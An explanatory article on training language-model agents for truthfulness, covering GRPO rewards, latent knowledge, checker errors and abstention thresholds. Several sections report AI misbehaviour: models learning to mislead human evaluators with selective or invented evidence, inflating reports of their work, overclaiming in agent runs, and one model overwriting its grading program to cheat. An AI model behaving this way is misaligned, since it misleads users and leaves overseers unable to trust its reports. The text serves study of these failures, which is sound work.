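# Training AI agents to be truthful by rewarding true answers and penalising false ones

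## What is trained, what is rewarded and what developers can see

In training for truthfulness, developers ask an AI system questions, find out the true answers, and then reward the system for true answers and penalise it for false ones. Such training is needed because AI systems make false statements, sometimes by accident and sometimes deliberately, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes. But the method only works if somebody can find out the true answer. That is easy for many questions, but nobody can do it for others, including some that people would most like to ask. Much of the research concerns how a system trained on the easy questions will answer the rest.

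The usual technique is reinforcement learning. The system makes an attempt, a person or a program scores the attempt with a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The system being trained is the *agent*. It takes in information and chooses an output, which here is an answer to a question. Its *policy* is the rule by which it turns information into answers. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to raise, which theoretical papers also call the utility function or the training objective. Most agents of interest are language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and pick each token at random according to probabilities that the model computes. A language model may therefore give different answers to the same question. Its policy is a set of probabilities over possible answers, and training changes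 those probabilities.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, set out the problem with a small example, a weather reporter. The agent receives a weather report containing three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed) and a question such as "What is the temperature?", and it gives an answer. The developers have the same report, so they can use a very simple reward. Write Q for the question, M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the measurements, D for the agent's answer and U for the reward:

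U = 1 if Q asks for the value of a measurement Mᵢ and D states that value correctly

U = 0 otherwise

A reward of zero may not look like a penalty. It works as one because the algorithm compares answers with each other.

### One training step in numbers

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model to solve mathematics problems. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train language models to answer factual questions truthfully. GRPO samples several answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ.

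Suppose the report gives a temperature of 12 °C, and a poorly trained weather reporter answers the question four times and is right once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Groups of 8 or 16 answers are more usual, but *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used groups of four.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
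|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 9 °C | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 15 °C | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 10 °C | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The final number is called the *advantage*. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the tokens of the right answer become more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to their advantages. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives formulas for a toy policy with a single adjustable number, the log-odds of answering correctly. With a step size of 0.1, one step on this group of four raises that policy's chance of being right from 25% to 25.8%, or to 25.4% without the division by the standard deviation. Training consists of many such small steps over many questions.

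If all four answers had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the agent would have learnt nothing. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong, and the agent would learn nothing from them. If an agent repeats a falsehood every time it answers, this kind of training therefore cannot correct it until some attempt happens to come out differently.

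Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that doing so biases training towards questions that are very easy or very hard for the agent, because rewards in those groups hardly vary and dividing by a small standard deviation gives a large result. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this step. It also stops dividing by answer length, which had penalised long wrong answers less per token than short ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) criticises the use of the standard deviation more strongly, saying that in a group split seven to one, the formula "shouts loudest" about a question that is almost decided.

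That is true of the odd answer out but misleading about the group as a whole. With seven right answers and one wrong, the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65, against −1 for each wrong answer in a group split four to four, but the seven right answers get only +0.38 each. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the whole step is proportional to the standard deviation, which is 0.33 for the lopsided group and 0.50 for the even one. Without the division, the step is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, which is 0.11 for the lopsided group and 0.25 for the even one. So, other things being equal, dividing raises the lopsided question's weight from 44% to 66% of the even one's. This is a distortion, but the lopsided question still has less weight. Not all developers divide. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports that the model of the same name, built for advanced science and mathematics problems,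 learnt from rewards with the mean subtracted and no division.

Both versions use only the reward column. The algorithm has no information about why an answer received a 1 or a 0, and it cannot start until somebody has filled in the column.

### The missing arrow

If the developers ask the weather reporter whether the sun was shining, the agent can still answer, even though the report has no measurement of sunshine. Four attempts might give yes, yes, no and yes, but nobody can tell which of them should get a reward of 1.

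Friedl and colleagues describe the situation with a *causal influence diagram*, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues developed in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to work out what a given reward encourages. The diagram is a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow from one item to another means that the first directly influences the second, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides.

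A diagram of the weather reporter has a circle for sunshine, Y, at the top. Arrows run from it to three circles for temperature, rainfall and wind speed, since sunshine affects what the instruments record. Each measurement has an arrow to a square for the agent's answer, and so does the question. A diamond at the bottom represents the reward. It has arrows from the answer, the question and the measurements, because the developers compare these. Sunshine has no arrow to the answer or the reward.

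The missing arrow from sunshine to the reward blocks training. If two days have identical reports but only one is sunny, any reward that the developers compute from the question, the report and the answer must be the same for "yes, the sun was shining" on both days, although the answer is true on only one of them. The missing arrow from sunshine to the answer matters much less. If the developers had a record of sunshine and the agent did not, they could reward correct answers as before, and the agent would learn to infer sunshine from warmth and dry weather as well as those clues allow.

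If the report shows a warm, dry day, the developers might guess that it was sunny and reward the agent for agreeing. The reward would then depend on their guess, and wherever the guess is predictably wrong, training would favour the wrong answer.

### Observable to whom?

Friedl and colleagues call a variable *observable* for a decision if the decision-maker has direct access to it, and *latent* otherwise. In the diagram, each observable has an arrow into the decision. The same fact can therefore be observable for one party and latent for another. The developers, or whatever person, model or program evaluates answers for them, also make a decision when they choose a reward, and they have their own observables. In "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed in a 2021 report, "latent" has to mean latent for the people asking the questions. A latent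 variable in this sense is a fact that the developers cannot find out, so no reward can depend on it directly. The agent may or may not be able to observe it.

A fact can be latent for one party and observable for another. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, and astronomers first inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the predicted position and saw the planet about one degree away. Neptune was then observable for Galle but still latent for everyone without such a telescope. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow into Galle's decision. Developers can sometimes use an instrument to add a missing arrow into the reward. With a sunshine recorder at the weather station, questions about sunshine would become as easy to train on as questions about rain. There will always be other questions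 for which no such instrument exists.

Developers may not be able to judge an agent's answers even if they receive all the data it receives, because the agent may interpret that data better. Friedl and colleagues describe an autonomous drone that steers by a camera and by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and returns a cloud of points. A human operator receives both feeds live, so the drone and the operator observe the same data. Neither can observe the true size and shape of the objects ahead directly. But the operator cannot interpret the raw point cloud, so the drone's guesses about those objects may be much better.

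The weather is "observable" to the weather reporter's developers only through instrument readings, and the simple reward checks answers against those readings. If the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", an agent that repeats "no wind" in a gale still earns a reward of 1. Friedl and colleagues consider a version in which the developers check answers against a second station instead. An agent that knows about the jam then does best by ignoring the gauge and estimating the wind from how windy it usually is, or from the other measurements.

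### Truthful and honest

An answer is *truthful* if it is in fact true. It is *honest* if it states what the agent itself believes most likely to be true. Friedl and colleagues make this exact with two causal models, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the agent represents it. An answer y to a question about Y is truthful when Y = y in the world. It is honest when, given what the agent has observed, no other value of Y has a higher probability in the agent's own model:

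Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ

If the weather reporter's model gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, its honest answer under this definition is "the sun is shining", and it need not mention the 0.6. "Belief" here means the model of the world that the agent's choices reflect, whether or not machines have minds.

Honesty without truth is the ordinary honest mistake. A football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. On one occasion they wrongly report a player offside, and the referee rules accordingly. The call is honest and false, and nobody in the referee's position could have done better. For truth without honesty, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) cites Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, believes that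 his comrade Gris is hiding with cousins. To mislead his interrogators he tells them that Gris is in the cemetery, and by chance Gris is there. (The Encyclopedia calls this statement "untruthful", because philosophers often use the word for what a speaker believes to be false. Here, truthful refers only to the facts.)

A reward based on whether answers are true would give Ibbieta 1 and the referee 0. Such luck evens out over many answers, and Friedl and colleagues prove that the truthful policies and the honest ones are the same for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. Still, the two cases raise the question of why developers do not reward honesty directly.

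Developers usually cannot observe what an agent believes. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI systems, can sometimes establish what a model believes. Where it cannot, *The Singapore Consensus* regards honesty as operationally undefined. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of AI truthfulness, points out that a developer who wanted a system to be free to lie could build one whose beliefs nobody can read. It adds that a rule requiring only honesty could still leave people with a system that says false things because it believes them.

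Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) offer a partial way round this in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms, count a consistent reply as its belief, and compare that with what the model says under pressure to lie. This separates honesty (whether the statement matches the belief) from accuracy (whether the belief matches the facts). But the "belief" is itself an answer from the model, so the method would miss an agent that gave the same false answer in both settings. Developers who want a firmer basis for training have to rely on facts they can check.

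### What the developers get to choose

Friedl and colleagues use the term *training strategy* for everything the developers decide, which includes the reward, the training situations and the learning algorithm. For the weather reporter, the reward might be the 1-or-0 rule given above, but it can be any function of variables that the developers observe. The training situations might be reports from a region where the temperature averages 10 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. Reports from a hotter country, with an average of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, would be a different situation, which the developers might not have data for. The situations they can train on are usually a small part of what the agent could meet later. The learning algorithm, for example GRPO, takes an initial agent and a set of training data and returns a changed agent.

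Each row of that data records the situation, the policy the agent was following, the values of the observable variables (including the agent's answer) and the reward. Gathering more reports, penalising errors more harshly or switching to another algorithm would not add a column for sunshine. The trained agent will still answer questions about sunshine, but its answers will depend on how it generalises from what it learnt about temperature, rain and wind. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that the agent will generalise honestly.

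## Choosing questions whose answers can be checked

To reward true answers, developers need a source of truth for every training question. This source can be a list of reference answers, an instrument, a program or a person, and all of these are sometimes wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of such errors and conclude that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the agent can find and reproduce it.

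### Reference answers

Reference answers suit questions that somebody has already answered, such as exam problems and questions about well-documented facts. A simple program can compare an agent's answer with the reference using very little computation, but it may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers such programs accept are correct, but the programs accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

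A model judge, a language model that compares the answer with the reference, handles differences in wording better, but it costs more to run and tends to accept more wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, while one rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. Some judges have approved an answer that was just a single colon. Reference answers can also be wrong, as are 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

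Wei and colleagues trained the same model with each kind of checker. With a rule-based program, the agent learnt to decline to answer almost every time. It gave false answers to 3.6% of questions, and its truthfulness score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of false ones) was −3.6, so it gave practically no right answers. With a model judge, 19.4% of its answers were false and it scored 37.2. A likely reason for the difference is that their reward ranks declining to answer above giving an answer that the checker rejects. If the program often rejected right answers, the agent did best by declining.

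They also had three different models judge the finished agent. The judges gave it scores of 37.2, 35.6 and 39.7, and gave the untrained model 5.3, 1.9 and 6.5. Changing the judge moved the agent's score by up to about 4 points, while training raised it by 32 to 34. The judges ranked models differently only in a close comparison, where a model that had learnt to imitate reference answers scored below the untrained model under two judges and slightly above it under the third. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent judges would be, because judge models tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judge models were worth about two independent votes.

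### Withheld measurements

Developers can also check answers against a measurement that the agent does not see, such as one from the second weather station that Friedl and colleagues describe. This works for anything an instrument records, and for events whose outcome becomes known later. A new instrument may be expensive, but hiding a value the developers already have costs almost nothing.

Two instruments rarely agree exactly, so developers have to accept answers within some tolerance, which an agent can exploit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to the program that checked the results. In one version, the program accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the right one. By about step 50 of 500 it was accepting nearly every answer, and learning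 stalled. In another version, they halved the range so that it covered errors on only one side of the right answer. The program then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the results were worse, particularly for the larger model. A one-sided tolerance seems to push a model steadily towards guessing too high or too low.

The agent must also be unable to alter the measurement. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a programming experiment in which a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. The model ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

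### Tests and proofs

Developers can check answers about computer code by running the code on test inputs. Running a test takes little effort, but somebody has to write it. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes may still have a fault that the tests missed. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, the success rates of the models they tested fell by as much as 19% to 29%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repairs to real software, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a wrong repair that passed the tests.

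Adding tests does not always help. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct repair. A procedure that ran each new test before keeping it did better, fixing 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60.

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. However, a question can change meaning when it is translated into that language, and Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. An audit of five benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. When one system automatically translated answers into Lean and then proved them, about one in six accepted answers was wrong.

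### Human judgement

Human judges can assess answers that no program can, but they are expensive and inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that, in one dataset, people's ratings of identical content spanned the entire scale. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people which of two texts they preferred and then secretly swapped their choices. They missed 91% of the swaps. Both results concern preferences, and people may be more consistent when judging plain facts.

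A more serious problem is that an agent can learn to persuade its evaluators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements, train a *reward model* to predict them, and train the agent to get high scores from the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this made answers more correct or only more convincing. One model chose between two answers to each question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. For each task, people judged answers to 250 questions from before and after training. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and a correct verdict earned them $3 for reading and up to $9 for programming.

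| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

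Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training in the first case, the evaluators did worse than chance. The reading model had learnt to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

The time limit probably matters a great deal, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in three minutes. The "correct" answers came from groups of people with no time limit, so human judgement was easy to mislead under time pressure even though it was otherwise reliable enough to serve as the truth. The programming result also depends less on human judgement than it seems. Wen and colleagues had noticed that their evaluators usually tried only a few simple tests, so they imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest ones.

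These were small models from 2024, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An evaluator who checked each statement separately would miss paltering.

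Evaluators may also see only part of what an agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under some conditions, RLHF is then certain to produce one or both of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes its performance look better than it was, for example by leaving a failed step out of its report. In *overjustification*, it goes to excessive lengths to make a good impression. If developers know what the evaluators could not see and account for it, they can sometimes work out from the feedback what the evaluators wanted, but in other realistic cases the feedback does not contain enough information.

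Evaluators should be better able to check an agent's claims if they can see the work itself. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran nine recent models on 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific research agent. Three judge models read a record of each run, opened the files it had produced, and tagged runs that claimed more than the work supported. The share of assessments with this tag ranged from 6.4% for gpt-5.6-sol to 68.2% for gemini-3.6-flash. Ability did not fully explain the differences, since gpt-5.6-luna and claude-opus-5 had similar overall scores but rates of 9.7% and 32.6%.

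The judging cost about 21 cents per assessment, far less than Wen and colleagues paid people, but no person checked the judges' work. In 54.4% of runs, at least one judge tagged overclaiming, but all three did so in only 12.9%. The model with the lowest overclaiming rate was also one of the judges. It gave lower scores than the other two judges overall, but it was noticeably easier on its own work than on other models'. The results show that overclaiming is common and varies widely between models, but not which training methods cause it.

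### Random and learnable errors

Suppose an agent has to say whether a program contains a bug, and an evaluator judges whether its answer is right. One evaluator gets a tenth of its verdicts wrong at random. Another is wrong only because it always misses one kind of bug, such as a failure on an empty list.

| Evaluator | Average reward for the true answer | Average reward for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
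| Wrong at random a tenth of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Never notices this kind of bug | 0 | 1 |

If 1% of the programs have only the unnoticed kind of bug, the second evaluator is right 99% of the time and the first 90%. But the second trains the agent to give false answers, because an agent that copied its mistakes would earn an average reward of 1, while one that always told the truth would earn 0.99. With the first evaluator, a truthful agent would earn an average of 0.9, and no other policy could earn more.

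If an evaluator randomly rejects a share *a* of true answers and accepts a share *b* of false ones, true answers receive an average reward of 1 − *a* and false ones receive *b*. Training depends on the difference, 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 0.8 when both error rates are 10%, zero when both are 50%, and negative when both are higher. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, and a model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But another model's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

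### The evaluation simulator

Friedl and colleagues prove a general result about the second kind of evaluator. Let E be the answer that the evaluator considers right, so that the reward is 1 if the agent's answer matches E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, in some training situation and for some question about a fact Y,

most likely value of E, given what the agent observes ≠ most likely value of Y, given what the agent observes

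By their Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. An agent is robustly capable if it follows the best possible policy in every situation under consideration. Such an agent becomes an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer its evaluator would judge true, whatever the agent itself believes.

The proof is short:

1. An answer earns 1 only if it matches E, so its expected reward is the probability that the evaluator considers it right.
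2. The best policy is therefore to give the most likely value of E, and a robustly capable agent does so.
3. Where the mistake occurs, this differs from the most likely value of Y.
4. By an earlier theorem, a sufficiently capable agent's best guess about Y is correct.
5. The agent therefore says one thing and believes another.

If a tenth of the verdicts are wrong at random, the answer most likely to be true is also the most likely verdict, so the agent still earns the most by answering honestly. But the agent can learn the pattern of random errors if they all go in one direction. Suppose the evaluator misses a random 20% of bugs and never reports a bug that is not there. If the agent thinks a program has a bug with probability 0.6, the evaluator will report one with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Answering "no bug" then earns 0.52 on average, compared with 0.48 for "bug", so the agent earns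 more by giving the answer it thinks is probably false.

This example also shows a gap in the proof. The theorem behind step 4 applies only when the agent's observations determine the truth with certainty, and Theorem 5.1 doesn't state this condition. The gap can probably be fixed, because an agent with an exact model of the world would still know which value was most likely. A second gap is more serious, because step 4 needs an agent that performs well under a wide range of changes to its environment, while the formal version of Theorem 5.1 requires only the best policy in a training situation. An agent trained by the evaluator that misses empty-list failures might come to believe that programs with those failures have no bug. Its answers would then be honest but false. They would mislead a user who relies on them just as lies would, but a method for revealing the agent's beliefs would not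 help.

The theorem also describes a perfect learner, whereas real training can pick up an evaluator's mistakes without copying all of them. In experiments by Zhu and Kang, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, some or all of the reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were mistakes and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A learner that simulated the evaluator perfectly would have lost far more.

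Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent's answer affects only its reward. In Wen and colleagues' study, people read the agent's arguments and changed their verdicts in response. An agent that can persuade the people judging it has another way to earn rewards for false answers, which the theorem does not cover.

### Finding the errors in time

Egashira and colleagues compared random errors by the checker with errors that depend on how the agent writes. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. They then made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. A model trained with correct rewards reached 85.6% accuracy, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". The model rewarded for "Certainly" mostly kept its sound arithmetic and added the word at the start, while the one rewarded for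 "python" began writing code and making up its output.

The outcome depended largely on how often the model already used the words and whether its answers were better or worse than average when it did. Rare phrases that went with bad answers tended to disappear, because right answers without them earned the same reward. A learnable mistake therefore does damage only if the agent comes across it often enough to be rewarded for it.

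Developers cannot detect such mistakes from the rewards alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, compare a case in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong. If the checker accepts the same answers in both cases, the training records look the same, so no program that reads only those records can tell the cases apart. Developers therefore need *audits*, in which they check some of the accepted answers against a better source of truth. In a language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the fall.

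Audits may have to be frequent. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every ten steps was mostly enough when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, but they needed it every second step when accuracy would otherwise have collapsed. In most cases the models kept using the pattern that the faulty checker rewarded and learnt to combine it with right answers.

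### Hard questions, unanswerable questions and unusual conditions

An agent learns little from questions it always gets right, so training needs hard ones, which are often the hardest to check. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter. The most useful questions are hard for the agent but have answers the developers can easily check, such as a question about a measurement they have hidden from the agent.

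Hard questions also make guessing easier to detect. On questions that almost none of Wei and colleagues' methods could answer, some agents trained only for accuracy gave false answers nearly every time. The agent trained to prefer abstaining over guessing answered 15.5% falsely and abstained on the rest. Questions of the form "Which is larger, A or B?" encourage guessing because they supply the possible answers. The untrained model answered 39.8% of these falsely, compared with 16.5% for the agent trained to prefer abstaining.

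Developers may want to find out which questions the agent can't answer before they reward it for saying "I don't know". Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. This takes a lot of computation, and the marks go out of date as the model learns, which may be why adding them did not improve the best version of their reward. Developers can also create unanswerable questions. If they remove the wind reading from a weather report, along with anything that would help to estimate it, they know the agent has no basis for answering a question about the wind.

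They can create unusual conditions in a similar way. To imitate the jammed wind gauge, they could change the reading to "no wind" in some reports, tell the agent that the gauge has jammed, and keep the original reading as the reference answer. The agent would then have to estimate the wind from the other measurements. If every gauge in the training data worked, an agent that only repeated the reading would get as much reward as one that tried to work out how windy it was.

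## Setting the reward for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

When an agent does not know an answer, it can guess or say "I don't know". The weather reporter's 1-or-0 reward gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so the agent loses nothing by guessing and is sometimes right. To teach it to admit ignorance, developers have to give a wrong answer a lower reward than an *abstention*, meaning any reply that declines to answer. The gap between the two rewards determines how sure the agent should be before it answers.

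### The answering threshold

Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer cost L and an abstention earn a. If the agent has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining earns a for certain. The agent therefore does better by answering when p(1 + L) − L > a, that is, when

p > (L + a) / (1 + L)

| Cost of a wrong answer, L | Reward for abstaining, a | Answer when p is above |
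|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (always guess) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Suppose the wind gauge has jammed, and the weather reporter gives a probability of 0.6 that the wind was strong. With L = 1 and a = 0, answering "strong" earns 0.2 on average, so the reporter should answer. With L = 3, the same answer earns −0.6 on average, so the reporter should abstain.

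Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer set the same confidence threshold for answering as rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1, because halving the first set and adding 0.5 produces the second. GRPO normalises the rewards within each group, so both sets lead to identical advantages. Developers who use GRPO therefore only need to choose the threshold.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, credit this rule to the engineer C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied machines that classify patterns and can reject unclear ones. Chow's rule is to reject a pattern when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold set by the values assigned to errors, rejections and correct classifications. With the rewards above, that threshold is (L + a)/(1 + L).

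*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes "confidence targets", which apply the same rule in reverse. The developer picks a threshold t, tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and sets the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t). If L = t/(1 − t), then 1 + L = 1/(1 − t), so the threshold L/(1 + L) equals t. The 2026 paper in *Nature* mostly uses a version with no penalty and a reward of t for abstaining, which also gives a threshold of t.

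### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements, to two causes. One is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The model can learn the patterns of grammar this way, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that has never read a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

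In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false answers is roughly at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many others never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are approximately calibrated, which pretraining encourages, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors.

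The other cause is how developers test models afterwards. If a test counts only right answers, L and a are both zero and abstaining is never the best choice. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its instructions an abstention could still score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

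Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty per error exceeds about 0.08 points. When the models were told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed nearly every time and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

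Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend *open rubrics*, questions that state how the test will score errors and abstentions. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple method for reducing hallucinations in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. On the ordinary test, the method reduced errors but also accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. With open rubrics, models using a version of the method scored better at every penalty from 0 to 9.

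Without that method, all four models had negative average scores at L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have done better to abstain every time. The questions stated the penalty, but the models had not been trained with it. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough.

### Two rewards or three

Wei and colleagues trained models with TruthRL, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the threshold is 0.5. They compared it with a two-valued reward that gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a = −1 and the threshold is zero.

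The difference is easy to see in a GRPO group of four answers, one of which is an abstention:

| The other three answers | Advantage of abstaining, two-valued reward | Advantage of abstaining, three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| 3 right | −1.73 | −1.73 |

If one of four answers is "I don't know" and the other three are wrong, the two-valued reward gives all four −1. Every advantage is then zero, so the agent learns nothing from the abstention. If the group contains a right answer, the abstention gets the same negative advantage as an error. Training therefore either has no effect on abstention or reduces it, and in Wei and colleagues' experiment the abstention rate quickly fell almost to zero.

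With the three-valued reward, an abstention gains when wrong answers outnumber right ones and loses when right answers outnumber wrong ones. More generally, GRPO reinforces abstention exactly when

right answers / (right + wrong answers) < (L + a) / (1 + L)

This is the same as the answering threshold, with the agent's success rate in the group replacing p. The agent's repeated attempts at the same question give an estimate of its confidence, so developers do not have to measure it. The table's second row shows that Wei and colleagues' reward does not always discourage abstention in groups with at least one right answer, although they say it does. They did find, however, that abstention in such groups declined over training.

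### What TruthRL gained and lost

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. Questions in NaturalQuestions need a single fact, those in HotpotQA require a model to combine facts, and those in MuSiQue require several such steps. The researchers ran each test with and without *retrieval*, which gives the model documents that may contain the answer.

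They compared TruthRL with several alternatives:

- **Prompting** tells the untrained model to say "I don't know" when uncertain.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate reference answers.
- **R-Tuning** does the same but replaces the reference with "I don't know" on questions the model cannot answer.
- **Rejection-sampling fine-tuning** trains the model on its own successful reasoning, plus reasoning that ends in "I don't know" for questions it cannot answer.
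- **RLHF** uses human feedback, as described above.
- **RLKF**, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, trains the model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on CRAG with retrieval:

| Method | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
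| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with prompting, TruthRL reduced false answers by 24.1 percentage points. Abstentions rose by 16.3 points and right answers by 7.8, so the increase in abstentions accounts for only part of the drop in false answers.

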